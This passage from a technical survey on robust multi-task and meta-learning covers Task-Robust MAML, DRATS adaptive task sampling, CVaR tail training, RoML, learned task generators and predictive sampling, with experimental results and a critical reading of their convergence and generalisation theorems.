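The entries of $q+sL$ usually don't add up to one, so the projection $\Pi$ replaces them with the nearest valid set of weights. With the three gaps above and a step size of 1, equal weights become 0.07, 0.17 and 0.77, and a second update gives exactly 0, 0 and 1. Exponentiated weights never reach zero. The additive rule can set a weight to zero, but the next update may raise it again.

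The algorithm stores a weight for every task, so the list has to be short. If every set of five Omniglot characters were a task, the 1,200 training characters would give about 20 trillion tasks. Collins and colleagues give this as their reason for grouping the problems by alphabet.

In the first experiment, a network had to fit a sine wave after seeing five or ten points on it and taking one gradient step. The waves had amplitudes between 0.1 and 5, and larger amplitudes were harder to fit. The researchers divided this range into 490 intervals and treated each as a task. They trained the network on 95 easy tasks, with amplitudes up to 1.05, and 5 hard ones, with amplitudes above 4.95. They then tested it on all 490 tasks, most of which were absent from training.

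| Points seen | Method | Mean error | Worst task error | Standard deviation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | MAML | 1.02 | 3.89 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Task-Robust MAML | 1.09 | 2.82 | 0.43 |
| 10 | MAML | 0.66 | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| 10 | Task-Robust MAML | 0.77 | 1.68 | 0.25 |

The worst error fell by about 28% with five points and 35% with ten. Both methods drew training tasks with equal probability, so the moving weights probably caused the drop. The mean error rose slightly, within the margin of error, even though hard tasks were much more common in testing than in training. The paper's theorem on new tasks covers only mixtures of the training tasks, so it doesn't apply to most of this test. A wave of amplitude 3, for example, is not such a mixture.

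The Omniglot results show a larger effect and a larger drawback. Each cell in the table gives MAML's accuracy first, then Task-Robust MAML's. The last row and the column with equally weighted alphabets come from an earlier version of the paper.

| Problem | Training mean, weighted by number of problems | Training mean, alphabets equal | Worst training alphabet | Mean on new alphabets | Worst new alphabet |
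|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters, 1 example each | 98.4 → 97.4 | 96.6 → 97.5 | 82.4 → 95.0 | 93.5 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 85.3 |
| 20 characters, 1 example each | 99.2 → 92.2 | 76.5 → 90.0 | 33.9 → 82.4 | 67.6 → 74.3 | 49.7 → 58.4 |
| 20 characters, 5 examples each | 99.7 → 98.5 | 86.4 → 98.0 | 50.3 → 94.6 | 80.0 → 87.6 | 67.9 → 78.2 |

With twenty characters and one example of each, the weighted mean fell, but the mean with every alphabet counted equally rose by 13.5 points. The mean on new alphabets also rose in both twenty-character settings, but the earlier version reports that it fell from 85.9% to 83.6% with ten characters and one example.

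It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the adversary. MAML's sampling favoured large alphabets, while Task-Robust MAML started from equal weights. Equal weighting alone might have closed much of the gap, but the paper doesn't compare against MAML trained that way. The adversary also changed the weights slowly. For the twenty-character problems, Collins and colleagues set its step size to 0.00001, so an alphabet whose loss stayed one unit above the average for all 60,000 iterations would have gained only about 0.6 in weight.

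A third experiment, on photographs from mini-ImageNet, has the same complication. It used eight training tasks, each with six to ten image classes. Collins and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst training task rose from 48.0% to 60.7%, while the weighted mean fell from 70.1% to 63.2%. On four new tasks, the worst accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 45.9%. They warn that average performance can fall when some tasks are outliers, and that the method does not protect against deliberately corrupted tasks.

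### Return gaps and adaptive sampling

In reinforcement learning an agent collects its own data, so the task weights can also determine which tasks it collects data from. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) introduced DRATS, a method that does this. Its agents receive a label for the current task and don't have to infer it. Standard multi-task training gives every task the same number of interactions, which is more than the easy tasks need and too few for the hard ones.

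Raw returns are a poor guide to which task is hardest, because their scales differ. In one benchmark, the researchers counted a swimming robot as having solved its task at a return of 90 and a humanoid at 5,000. An adversary that looked only for low returns would stay on the swimmer. DRATS therefore uses the return gap

$$g_i(\theta)=\max\{J_i^{\mathrm{ref}}-J_i(\theta),\,0\},$$

where $J_i$ is the agent's expected return on task $i$ and $J_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference return. In practice it divides the gap by the distance between the reference and the return of a random policy, so 0 means the agent has reached the reference and 1 means it does no better than chance. If the reference is the best achievable return, the unscaled gap is the agent's regret on the task.

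The best achievable return is rarely known, so DRATS uses a reference return instead. For tasks with no clear notion of success, the reference is the highest return observed so far. This can fail when the agent is stuck, because its poor return becomes the reference, the gap between the two looks small, and the task loses weight. For robot manipulation tasks, which have a success criterion, the reference starts at the theoretical maximum of 5,000 and drops to the highest observed return once the agent succeeds more than half the time.

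A designer who knows what return each task requires can set it as a constraint instead. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2024), in *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average return subject to a lower and an upper bound on each task. A task below its lower bound gains weight until it meets the bound. Training then returns to improving the average, which a strict worst-case objective does not reward. The method requires bounds that can all be met together, with some margin. DRATS does not need this condition and spreads any shortfall across tasks as evenly as possible.

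In language-model training with an unrestricted adversary, *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that the worst task's weight quickly spiked towards one and the others fell to almost nothing. DRATS prevents this with a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from equal weights. The best weights under the penalty are

$$q_i^*\ \propto\ e^{g_i/\lambda},$$

the same exponential form as for a KL ball. (Corrado and colleagues write $\eta$ for $1/\lambda$.) At λ = 1/4, one of their settings, gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give target weights of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.87. In the main experiments each update moves the current weights halfway to the target on a logarithmic scale, so from equal weights the first update gives 0.16, 0.19 and 0.65. The influence of an old gap also halves with every update. A task the agent has just learned therefore loses weight quickly, unlike under the unpenalised rule.

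A minimum sampling probability of $1/(4k)$, a quarter of an equal share, keeps the agent practising all $k$ tasks. With ten tasks and 200 episodes per batch, even a solved task gets about five episodes. The minimum also keeps the gap estimates usable. In small-batch tests, a solved task could be missing from a batch. Its estimated return then defaulted to zero, so its gap looked very large, and a large step size moved much of the sampling back to it.

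These settings also determine how much of the training goes to an impossible task. Suppose the agent has solved every task but one, and can do no better than chance on that one. In the ten-task benchmark, where λ = 1/8, the impossible task's target weight is 99.7%, which the minimum probability for the other nine tasks reduces to 77.5%. In the fifty-task benchmark, where λ = 1/3, the impossible task gets about 29%.

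### Results on simulated robots

Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with equal sampling and several other rules for choosing tasks. One favours tasks whose returns are changing fastest, and another favours tasks where the agent's value estimates are most wrong. A third, Hard First, samples from the unsolved tasks with the lowest returns. DRATS achieved the highest average return on all three robot benchmarks, and the improvement came from the hard tasks.

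MuJoCo6 consists of six tasks in which an agent learns to move a simulated body. All methods did about equally well on four of them. DRATS was the only one to solve both of the others, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. It gave Ant 40–70% of the sampling for the first 50 million steps, while the other methods gave it about 30% at most and made no progress on it. On Humanoid, the rule that samples tasks by how fast their returns change was slower than equal sampling. Returns rose slowly there, so the rule rarely sampled the task although the agent was far from solving it.

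MT10 and MT50 are Meta-World's suites of ten and fifty manipulation tasks. On the three MT10 tasks that separated the methods most, DRATS took 6 million steps to exceed the return that equal sampling reached by the end of training. On MT50, it sampled hard tasks, such as disassembling an object, two to three times as much and reached clearly higher returns on them. Agents trained with Hard First repeatedly lost skills after the method marked a task as solved and stopped training on it. Hard First was designed for algorithms that keep old data in a replay buffer. The algorithms in this comparison don't, so the result may understate how well it works in its original setting.

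Unlike Task-Robust MAML, DRATS improved average performance as well as performance on the worst tasks. Task labels probably reduce the trade-off between the two. DRATS also takes interactions away mainly from tasks the agent has already solved, where extra data helps little. In a gridworld with four goals at increasing distances, DRATS learned fastest whether the tasks shared a network or each had its own, so its advantage did not depend on skills carrying over between tasks.

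### Sampling against reweighting

The same task weights can control either how often the agent practises each task or how much each task counts in the learner's gradient. DRATS uses the weights to choose which tasks to practise, while Task-Robust MAML uses them to scale each task's gradient. The expected gradient is the same either way, but the accuracy of the estimate from a batch differs. Suppose one of ten tasks has a weight of 0.5 and a batch contains 100 episodes. Sampling by weight gives that task about 50 episodes. Sampling all tasks equally gives it ten, each counted five times, and an average of ten episodes has five times the variance of an average of fifty.

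Corrado and colleagues tested this in the gridworld over 50 runs. The agent learned much more slowly with reweighting than with adaptive sampling, and more slowly even than with equal sampling and no weights. Reweighting reduced the weight of the easy tasks, so the agent learned them later and had less knowledge to transfer to the hard ones, yet it collected no more data on the hard ones. To estimate gradients equally well on the four tasks, the agent needed data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4, from easiest to hardest.

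The researchers did not repeat this ablation on the robot benchmarks. However, An, Ying and Zhu found the same advantage in regression, classification and off-policy prediction (*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, 2020), so the result is less likely to be peculiar to the gridworld.

### What the convergence theorem supports

Corrado and colleagues prove that after enough updates $T$,

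$$\max_i\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_i(\theta_t)\ \le\ \min_\theta\,\max_i\, g_i(\theta)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the agent after update $t$ and ε is a chosen tolerance. On the right is the smallest worst-task gap that any single policy can achieve, plus the tolerance. The proof first shows that, because the adversary keeps raising the weights of badly handled tasks, the largest average gap is not much above the average weighted gap. It then assumes a low-regret learner, meaning one whose total weighted gap exceeds that of the best fixed policy by at most $C\sqrt T$ for some constant $C$. (This regret is a sum over the training run, not the shortfall on one task.) A weighted average of gaps can't exceed the largest gap, and the bound follows.

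The left-hand side is an average over all the agents that existed during training, so it may not describe any one of them. Policies C, D and E show this if their losses are treated as gaps. A learner that always picks the policy with the lowest weighted loss satisfies the low-regret assumption. It alternates between C and D, so its average gap is about 0.5 on each task. This is below the 0.6 that E achieves, so the theorem holds, but every agent produced during training has a worst gap of 1.

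If each task's loss were convex in the parameters, the difficulty would disappear, because averaging the agents' parameters would give an agent that does at least as well on each task as they did on average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* obtains its guarantee this way. Averaging the parameters of different neural networks does not generally have this effect. Storing all the policies and drawing one at random for each episode would instead preserve the bound in expectation. The DRATS experiments measure the final returns of a single trained agent.

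The low-regret assumption is a bigger problem. Corrado and colleagues say that online gradient descent satisfies it, and that in reinforcement learning this amounts to REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm. But the standard guarantee for gradient descent requires convex losses, and an agent's return is not a concave function of a neural network's parameters. Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017) explain in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* that low regret is computationally intractable for non-convex losses in general. If the task weights never changed, a low-regret learner would have to find the global minimum of a fixed loss, which is NP-hard. Hazan and colleagues instead aim for small gradients on average, a weaker target that efficient algorithms can reach.

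*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal return when the policy for a single task is stored as a table of action probabilities and the agent visits the states that an optimal policy would visit. Zeng and colleagues note that this property generally fails when one policy must handle several tasks, but holds if the tasks differ only in their rewards. Using a separate table for each labelled task would avoid the problem, because the labelled tasks then form one larger decision process. Neither result applies to the shared neural networks that DRATS trains.

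For non-convex losses, Collins and colleagues prove only that Task-Robust MAML approaches a point where the learner's gradient is small and the task weights are nearly the worst possible for that learner. The worst-case loss at such a point can still be high. Halving the tolerance can require 32 times as many gradient evaluations, compared with four times in the convex case.

The DRATS theorem would not explain the experiments even if its assumptions held. For ten tasks, gaps between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, it requires at least 7,500 updates, even for a learner with $C=0$. That is 750 million steps at MT10's batch size, whereas DRATS overtook equal sampling on the three hard tasks after 6 million steps, or about 60 updates. The theorem also prescribes an adversary step size of about 0.012, but the experiments used 4. The evidence for DRATS is therefore its measured returns, all of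 which are on tasks from the training list.

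## Finding and training on the tail of a large task space

Task-Robust MAML and DRATS store a weight for every task. This is impossible when tasks come from a continuous range, such as every body mass between half and twice the usual one, because training almost never draws the same task twice. The algorithm has to estimate where the hard tasks are from the few it has run recently, and the hard tasks change as the agent learns. It can run the agent on many tasks and discard the easy ones, shift the sampling distribution towards hard regions, or predict the loss on a task before running it.

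### Running a batch and keeping the worst tasks

The two-stage method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 trains the agent only on the hardest tasks in each batch. At each iteration it draws a batch of tasks from the training distribution, lets the agent adapt to each one and measures the losses. It estimates the quantile $v_\alpha$ from these losses, then updates the agent only on the tasks whose losses are at or above the estimate. With ten tasks and α = 0.3, the update uses the three with the highest losses. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, this means setting the threshold ξ to the estimated quantile and then taking one gradient step on the agent's parameters.

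Errors in the threshold matter more when the tail is small. For α up to one half, an estimate that is off by δ puts the formula's value at most $(1/\alpha-1)\,\delta$ above the true CVaR. This maximum is 2.3δ at α = 0.3 and 19δ at α = 0.05. Wang and colleagues prove that the CVaR falls at every step until the agent reaches a local optimum, but the proof requires the quantile error to stay below a bound proportional to the learning rate. The error of a batch quantile shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving the learning rate requires four times as many tasks per batch. A batch of only a few tasks is unlikely to keep the error below the bound.

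The method still worked well on the sine-wave problem. With ten points per wave and α = 0.3, the two-stage version of MAML had a mean error of 0.54 and a worst-task error of 1.70. Its worst-task error was about the same as Task-Robust MAML's, but its mean error was 30% lower, and 18% lower than ordinary MAML's. Wang and colleagues attribute the low mean to the shift in the task mixture between training and testing.

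On Omniglot's twenty-character problems, the method did worse than Task-Robust MAML even on its own objective. Trained at α = 0.5, it had a CVaR accuracy (the mean over the worst half of tasks) of 66.4% on new alphabets, against 68.5% for Task-Robust MAML. On the worst training alphabet, its accuracy was 57.9%, more than 24 points below Task-Robust MAML's. The choice of objective alone does not determine which agent does better on its worst tasks, because all these methods optimise their objectives only approximately.

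In 2024, Lv and colleagues refined the quantile estimate using kernel density estimation, which replaces each loss in the batch with a small bell curve and adds the curves together to form a smooth distribution. They then take the quantile from this distribution. In their measurements, this gave more accurate quantiles than the raw batch, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. Their theorem bounds the error by a quantity proportional to the width of the curves, but this bound cannot hold for very narrow curves, because as the width goes to zero the smooth distribution approaches the raw batch, which still has sampling error.

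The table gives accuracies on mini-ImageNet, in per cent, with α = 0.5. Each problem is to tell five image classes apart after seeing one example of each.

| Method | Training mean | Training worst | Training CVaR | New-task mean | New-task worst | New-task CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 46.6 | 44.7 | 44.6 |
| Task-Robust MAML | 63.2 | 60.7 | 62.1 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
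| MAML with exponential task weights | 67.0 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 |
| Two-stage, batch quantile | 70.2 | 63.4 | 67.2 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| Two-stage, kernel quantile | 70.4 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 49.9 | 47.2 | 48.1 |

The two-stage method improved the worst training task by about 15 points over MAML without lowering the mean. However, the mean and worst-task figures for MAML and Task-Robust MAML are the same as those Collins and colleagues published in 2020, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. (MAML's CVaR on new tasks cannot really be lower than its worst-task accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different calculations.)

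The kernel estimate added at most 0.6 points. Lv and colleagues attribute the small difference to small batches. Both estimators rank the tasks in the same order and differ only in where they place the cutoff, so with few tasks in a batch they will often select the same ones.

### The cost of discarded tasks

The two-stage method must evaluate $B/\alpha$ tasks to keep $B$ for the update. That is twice as many tasks as it keeps at α = 0.5, and twenty times as many at α = 0.05. Evaluating a task takes less computation than training on it, but the agent still has to adapt and produce its answers. Lv and colleagues list the extra time and memory as a limitation of their experiments with CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

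*Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (Rufolo, Piga and Forgione, 2025) tested whether the extra computation would be better used for ordinary training. System identification means learning to predict how a physical system responds to inputs. Each task is a simulated system. The model, a transformer with about 5.5 million parameters, reads 400 time steps of inputs and outputs from an unknown system and predicts its next outputs for a new input signal.

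All training began with 100,000 ordinary updates, because a new model's errors do not distinguish hard systems from easy ones. Using tail training from the start gave a similar result but took 40 hours instead of 32. After the first 100,000 updates, ordinary training used 32 systems per update, while tail training generated 80 and kept the worst 32, so α = 0.4. The table gives the mean prediction error over all test systems before the slash and the mean over the worst 40% after it. The random binary signal is an input type not used in training.

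| Training | Updates | Hours | Familiar inputs | Random binary signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 million | 17.3 | 0.088 / 0.173 | 0.232 / 0.604 |
| Ordinary, equal time | 1.22 million | 29 | 0.075 / 0.141 | 0.342 / 0.810 |
| Ordinary, equal number of systems | 1.75 million | 40 | 0.065 / 0.121 | 0.365 / 0.854 |
| Tail | 0.70 million | 29 | 0.070 / 0.129 | 0.223 / 0.547 |

With the same number of updates, tail training reduced the tail error on familiar inputs by about 25%, and it still did better with the same amount of time. But ordinary training did better on familiar inputs, even in the tail, when it used as many systems as tail training had generated. If simulating systems takes up most of the computation, it may therefore be better to train on every system generated.

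With the random binary signal, by contrast, the error of ordinary training rose by more than half with longer training. Rufolo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training systems and their inputs. Tail training avoided the rise, but it also made only 0.7 million updates. Ordinary training stopped at the same point had a mean error of 0.232, close to the 0.223 of tail training, so most of the apparent robustness could have come from stopping early.

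### Policy gradients on the worst tasks

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty. A policy-gradient method makes the actions in a sampled run more or less likely according to $R-b$, where $R$ is the run's return and $b$ is a baseline. The baseline usually comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the return from the current state, and a good critic greatly reduces the noise in the gradient. In ordinary training the baseline does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all runs sum to one, so making some runs more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, and the contributions of $b$ cancel.

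The critic's errors no longer cancel when the objective is CVaR over the runs of a single task. The gradient uses only the runs with the lowest returns, and the policy affects how likely such runs are. Suppose the quantile is −5, a run in the tail returns −10, and the critic had predicted −20. The return minus the baseline, $R-b$, is then +10, so the update makes this bad run more likely. In ordinary training, other runs would compensate for the critic's error on average, but many of them lie outside the tail. Greenberg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a critic can reverse the direction of the expected gradient. The only baseline that avoids this is the quantile itself, which makes $R-b$ zero or negative for every run in the tail. Researchers therefore had to do without a critic or accept a biased gradient.

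Greenberg and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when CVaR is taken over tasks. Let $J_\alpha$ be the mean return over the worst α share of tasks and $h_t$ the history of the current task. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\textstyle\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,h_t)\big]\ \Big|\ \tau\text{ in the tail}\Big]$$

for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on θ. The policy can change how the agent drives in the rain, but it can't change how often it rains. Once a task is in the tail, all of its runs count, including the good ones. Their probabilities sum to one, so the baseline cancels within each task.

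An update can still change which tasks are in the tail, but this does not affect the gradient. The tasks that cross the boundary all have an expected return equal to the quantile, and the share that leaves equals the share that enters, so the exchange does not change the tail's mean return.

This result supports a filter much like the two-stage method. The algorithm runs the agent on a batch of tasks, keeps those with the lowest mean returns and passes all their runs to any existing meta-learning algorithm. The exact result assumes that the filter finds the right tasks. In their experiments, Greenberg and colleagues gave each task a single trial of a few episodes, so the filter could keep an easy task or drop a hard one by chance. Selection then depends partly on the agent's own actions, which brings back some of the bias.

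The filter also wastes most of the sampled tasks. At α = 0.05, it uses only five of every hundred, so the variance of the gradient estimate is up to $1/\alpha = 20$ times what it would be with a batch of the same size made up entirely of tail tasks.

### RoML's adaptive sampler

To avoid this waste, Greenberg and colleagues developed RoML (Robust Meta RL), which draws more tasks from the tail. The designer must be able to control which tasks are used for training and describe each one numerically. The designer picks a family of distributions $D_\phi$ that includes the original distribution $D_{\phi_0}$. For example, rain intensity follows an exponential distribution whose mean the sampler can change. RoML then repeats the following steps, which adapt the cross-entropy method, a technique for sampling rare events.

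1. Draw a batch of tasks, most of them from the current $D_\phi$ and, if the designer wishes, a fixed share from the original distribution.
2. Run the agent on every task and update it on the whole batch.
3. Give each task drawn from $D_\phi$ the weight $D_{\phi_0}(\tau)/D_\phi(\tau)$, which corrects for oversampling, and use the weighted returns to estimate the α-quantile of the original distribution.
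4. Find the return below which the worst share β of the current batch falls, usually with β = 0.2. Take the higher of this return and the estimated α-quantile as the cut-off.
5. Choose the φ that best fits the tasks at or below the cut-off, using the weights from step 3.

The larger share β is necessary because the worst 5% of a small batch may be less than one task. The comparison in step 4 keeps the sampler from shifting towards ever more extreme tasks. If much of the batch lies in the original tail, the α-quantile becomes the cut-off and the fit uses all of those tasks.

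RoML doesn't optimise CVaR exactly, because the agent can train only on task mixtures that $D_\phi$ can represent. For body mass, Greenberg and colleagues used a one-parameter family of Beta distributions in which any change to φ moves probability towards one end of the range. If very light and very heavy bodies were both hard, this sampler could not favour both. Designing a sampler for few-shot classification is harder, because sets of image classes have no natural order along which to shift probability.

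With α = 0.01, RoML learned the safe route in Khazad-Dum, the world with the slippery bridge described earlier, much faster than the plain filter did. Once the agent avoided the bridge, rain no longer affected its return, and the sampler gradually went back to the original weather distribution.

The larger test used simulated bodies in twelve environments, with α = 0.05 and 30 training runs per method. These are the returns for the two-legged HalfCheetah, with VariBAD as the underlying algorithm.

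| What varies between tasks | VariBAD, tail | Plain filter, tail | RoML, tail | VariBAD, mean | RoML, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | −202 | −897 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| Body mass | 1072 | 38 | 1259 | 1558 | 1581 |
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 | 1616 | 1582 |
| Ten physical properties (first set) | 1126 | 120 | 1227 | 1893 | 1819 |

Although its gradient is unbiased in theory, the plain filter failed to learn in every HalfCheetah environment, even with many more steps. Greenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because few tasks remain in each update. CeSoR, a method for CVaR over runs, also did worse than VariBAD on the body-mass tasks, with a tail return of 902.

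RoML had a higher tail return than its underlying algorithm in all 18 comparisons, twelve with VariBAD and six with PEARL, another meta-learning algorithm. If RoML had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 260,000 times. The benefit varied a lot. With PEARL on the first set of ten physical properties, the tail return was 1140 without RoML and 1141 with it, with a standard deviation of 27 across runs. The mean return fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons and rose slightly in the other five.

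The sampler has to keep adapting as the agent learns, because the tasks that are hard for an untrained agent are evidently not the ones that stay hard. Greenberg and colleagues also tried a version that found the worst 5% of the first hundred tasks and trained only on those from then on. With ten physical properties varying, its tail return was 1056 on the first set, lower than VariBAD's 1126.

### Learned task generators

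RoML can only shift probability in ways its family of distributions allows. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed family with a normalising flow, a neural network made of a chain of invertible functions that turns a task from the initial distribution $p$ into another task. Because each step is invertible, the algorithm can compute exactly how likely any task is under the new distribution $q$. The agent trains on tasks from $q$, and the network then makes tasks with above-average losses more likely.

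The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[L]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q),$$

where λ sets the price of moving away from $p$. The arguments of the divergence are in the opposite order to those in the KL ball discussed earlier, and this changes the worst mixture. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}=\frac{\lambda}{\mu-L(\theta,\tau)},$$

where the constant μ is larger than any loss and makes the probabilities sum to one. The weights rise with the loss but never reach zero, so an ideal generator keeps producing every kind of task. A real network trained on small batches comes only roughly close to this. When the researchers set λ to zero on the sine-wave problem, the generator collapsed onto a narrow band of tasks, and the agent then did badly on the original distribution.

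Their method, AR-MAML, looks best when the test tasks come from its own generator. On sine waves with a uniform initial distribution and α = 0.5, its CVaR error on generated tasks was 0.671, against 0.836 for the two-stage method. But AR-MAML had trained against that generator and the other methods had not. On the initial distribution, a fairer comparison, the errors were 0.782 for AR-MAML and 0.793 for the two-stage method. Across six combinations of problem and initial distribution, AR-MAML had the lower CVaR error on the initial distribution in four, and the two-stage method had the lower error in the other two. Most of the margins were small.

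The generator's distribution also shows which tasks are hard. For sine waves, it sampled large amplitudes more often. For a pendulum, it sampled heavy, long pendulums and light, short ones less often, which suggests that their motion was easier to predict. A designer could use this distribution to look for gaps in the training data. Like RoML, the method needs a numerical description of each task.

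### Predicting difficulty before running the agent

The losses from earlier batches contain information about tasks that the agent has not yet run. If heavy bodies were hard a moment ago, a slightly heavier one is probably hard too. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, use this to avoid running tasks only to discard them. A small neural network learns from past pairs of task descriptions and losses. At each iteration it looks at a large pool of candidate tasks and predicts the loss on each, with a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The algorithm selects the tasks with the highest scores

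$$\gamma_0\,m+\gamma_1\,\sigma,$$

where $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ are fixed weights. It runs the agent only on these tasks, updates it on all of them and adds their losses to the record. The second term sends some of the training to tasks whose difficulty is uncertain, so that the algorithm does not keep returning to the same hard region.

Predictive sampling removes most of the extra time and memory. On few-shot image classification, the two-stage filter at α = 0.5 took 1.33 times as long as average training and used 1.61 times the memory, while predictive sampling needed 1.01 times as much of each. On sine waves, predictive sampling took 1.14 times as long as average training, compared with about 1.5 times for the filter. The predictor accounts for a larger share of the computation there because the agent is tiny.

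The predictions are only moderately accurate. On sine waves, predicted and measured losses had a correlation between 0.4 and 0.8. In Lunar-Lander, a simulated landing task in which the engine strength varies, the correlation rose above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. These correlations cover only the selected tasks, which all have high scores, so they may understate how well the predictor separates hard tasks from easy ones. But they also leave out any hard tasks the predictor missed, because the agent never ran those.

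Even rough predictions seem to be useful. On the HalfCheetah body-mass tasks with PEARL, Wang and colleagues report a CVaR return at α = 0.05 more than 9% above that of average training, and a mean return about 10% above RoML's. In Lunar-Lander, the two-stage filter had a lower mean return than average training and also did badly in the tail. They say that choosing tasks purely by loss can lead the agent to practise unsolvable ones. Predictive sampling had the highest returns in Lunar-Lander, which they credit to the uncertainty term. That seems plausible, since uncertainty about an unsolvable task should fall as failures accumulate, while its predicted loss stays high.

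The candidate pool has to be moderate in size. On sine waves, a pool eight times the size of the training batch gave worse mean errors than a smaller one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to too much training on one region of the task space. A larger pool also changes the objective, because taking the worst eighth of the candidates is an attempt to train at α = 1/8. *Fast and Robust* (2025), a successor to *Model Predictive Task Sampling*, addresses the concentration on one region more directly by drawing predicted losses at random from the predictor's distribution and then searching for a varied set of hard tasks.

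A predictor trained on past losses is also slightly out of date. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* that it learns how hard tasks were for the previous version of the agent, but is used to select tasks for the updated one. An update can make the harder of two tasks the easier one. They bound the prediction error by the sum of two terms. One comes from fitting the predictor to limited data, and the other is proportional to the learning rate and remains no matter how many tasks the predictor has seen.

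Their alternative is a transformer that reads the latest batch of tasks and losses and predicts the losses after the next update. It trains on pairs of consecutive batches from a short window of recent history, with less weight on older pairs, so the method needs no extra runs. If the transformer captures the direction in which losses are moving, the lag term shrinks to the order of the squared learning rate. But the transformer's own prediction error replaces this term, and the theory does not show that this error is small. Wen and colleagues report that in experiments the method gave more reliable difficulty estimates and better performance, both in robust meta-reinforcement learning and in training a single policy on randomised simulators.

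They also use the predictor to choose prompts for language models, but there they favour prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time, whereas robust sampling chooses the tasks with the highest predicted loss. A curriculum built with the same predictor can therefore speed up learning without making the agent any more robust to its worst tasks.

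## What is guaranteed on unseen tasks

The experiments above tested agents on particular collections of tasks, but a theorem can also cover untested tasks if they relate to the training tasks in a stated way. An unseen task may be a new problem of a kind used in training, a new draw from the training distribution, or a draw from a distribution that has shifted since training. Published theorems often cover less than the accompanying experiments.

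### New problems from listed tasks

Collins and colleagues treat each task as a distribution over episodes. An episode is one few-shot problem, such as telling five particular characters apart, with some examples for adaptation and others for testing. Training uses only $m_i$ episodes of task $i$, so the agent's average loss on them, $\hat L_i(\theta)$, may be lower than its expected loss on new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ tasks on the list satisfy

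$$L_i(\theta)\le \hat L_i(\theta)+c_i,\qquad c_i=2R_i+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2m_i}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The term $R_i$, called the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the agents available to the learner can fit random noise on $m_i$ episodes. A learner that can fit noise can also fit accidental features of its training episodes. With 25 tasks, losses between 0 and 1, 1,000 episodes per task and δ = 0.05, the second part of $c_i$ is about 0.06.

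Their theorem on new tasks follows in two steps. Suppose a share $a_i$ of the new task's episodes comes from listed task $i$. The expected loss on the new task is then the average of the listed tasks' losses with weights $a_i$, and an average cannot exceed its largest entry:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\sum_i a_i L_i(\theta)\ \le\ \max_i \hat L_i(\theta)+\sum_i a_i c_i .$$

The inequality holds for any agent, so the only advantage of min-max training here is that it makes the first term on the right as small as possible. For example, apart from sampling error, an agent's error rate on any mixture of the Omniglot training alphabets is at most its error rate on the worst of them. Lv and colleagues state the same theorem for agents trained on the tail. The bound still contains the highest loss over the training tasks, which tail training lowers only indirectly.

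A mixture changes how often the agent meets each task but does not combine tasks into new ones. The theorem therefore does not cover 390 of the 490 test tasks in the sine-wave experiment, and the lower worst-task error over all 490 is a purely empirical result. The theorem also does not cover the new alphabets and image classes, because no mixture of training alphabets contains another alphabet's characters.

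A guarantee for the untrained amplitudes, between 1.05 and 4.95, would require assuming a limit on how fast the loss can change with amplitude. If the loss changes by at most $s$ per unit of amplitude, the loss at amplitude 3 is at most $1.95s$ above the loss at the nearest training amplitude. Collins and colleagues make no such assumption, so an agent could fit all the training waves perfectly and fail completely at amplitude 3 without contradicting their theorem.

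### How much data a list of tasks requires

Research on multi-distribution learning shows that the total amount of data need not grow in proportion to the number of tasks on the list, even though the bound above requires enough episodes from each task. In this setting, the learner can draw samples from any of $k$ unknown distributions and must find a classifier whose worst expected loss over them is within ε of the best achievable. The difficulty of learning one distribution depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the available classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way.

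Learning a single distribution takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so drawing equally from all $k$ distributions takes about $dk/\varepsilon^2$. In 2022 Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao introduced algorithms that need far fewer samples because they choose which distributions to sample as they learn. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) traces the improvements since then and gives the first algorithm that matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the rates, with an example that leaves out constants and logarithms.

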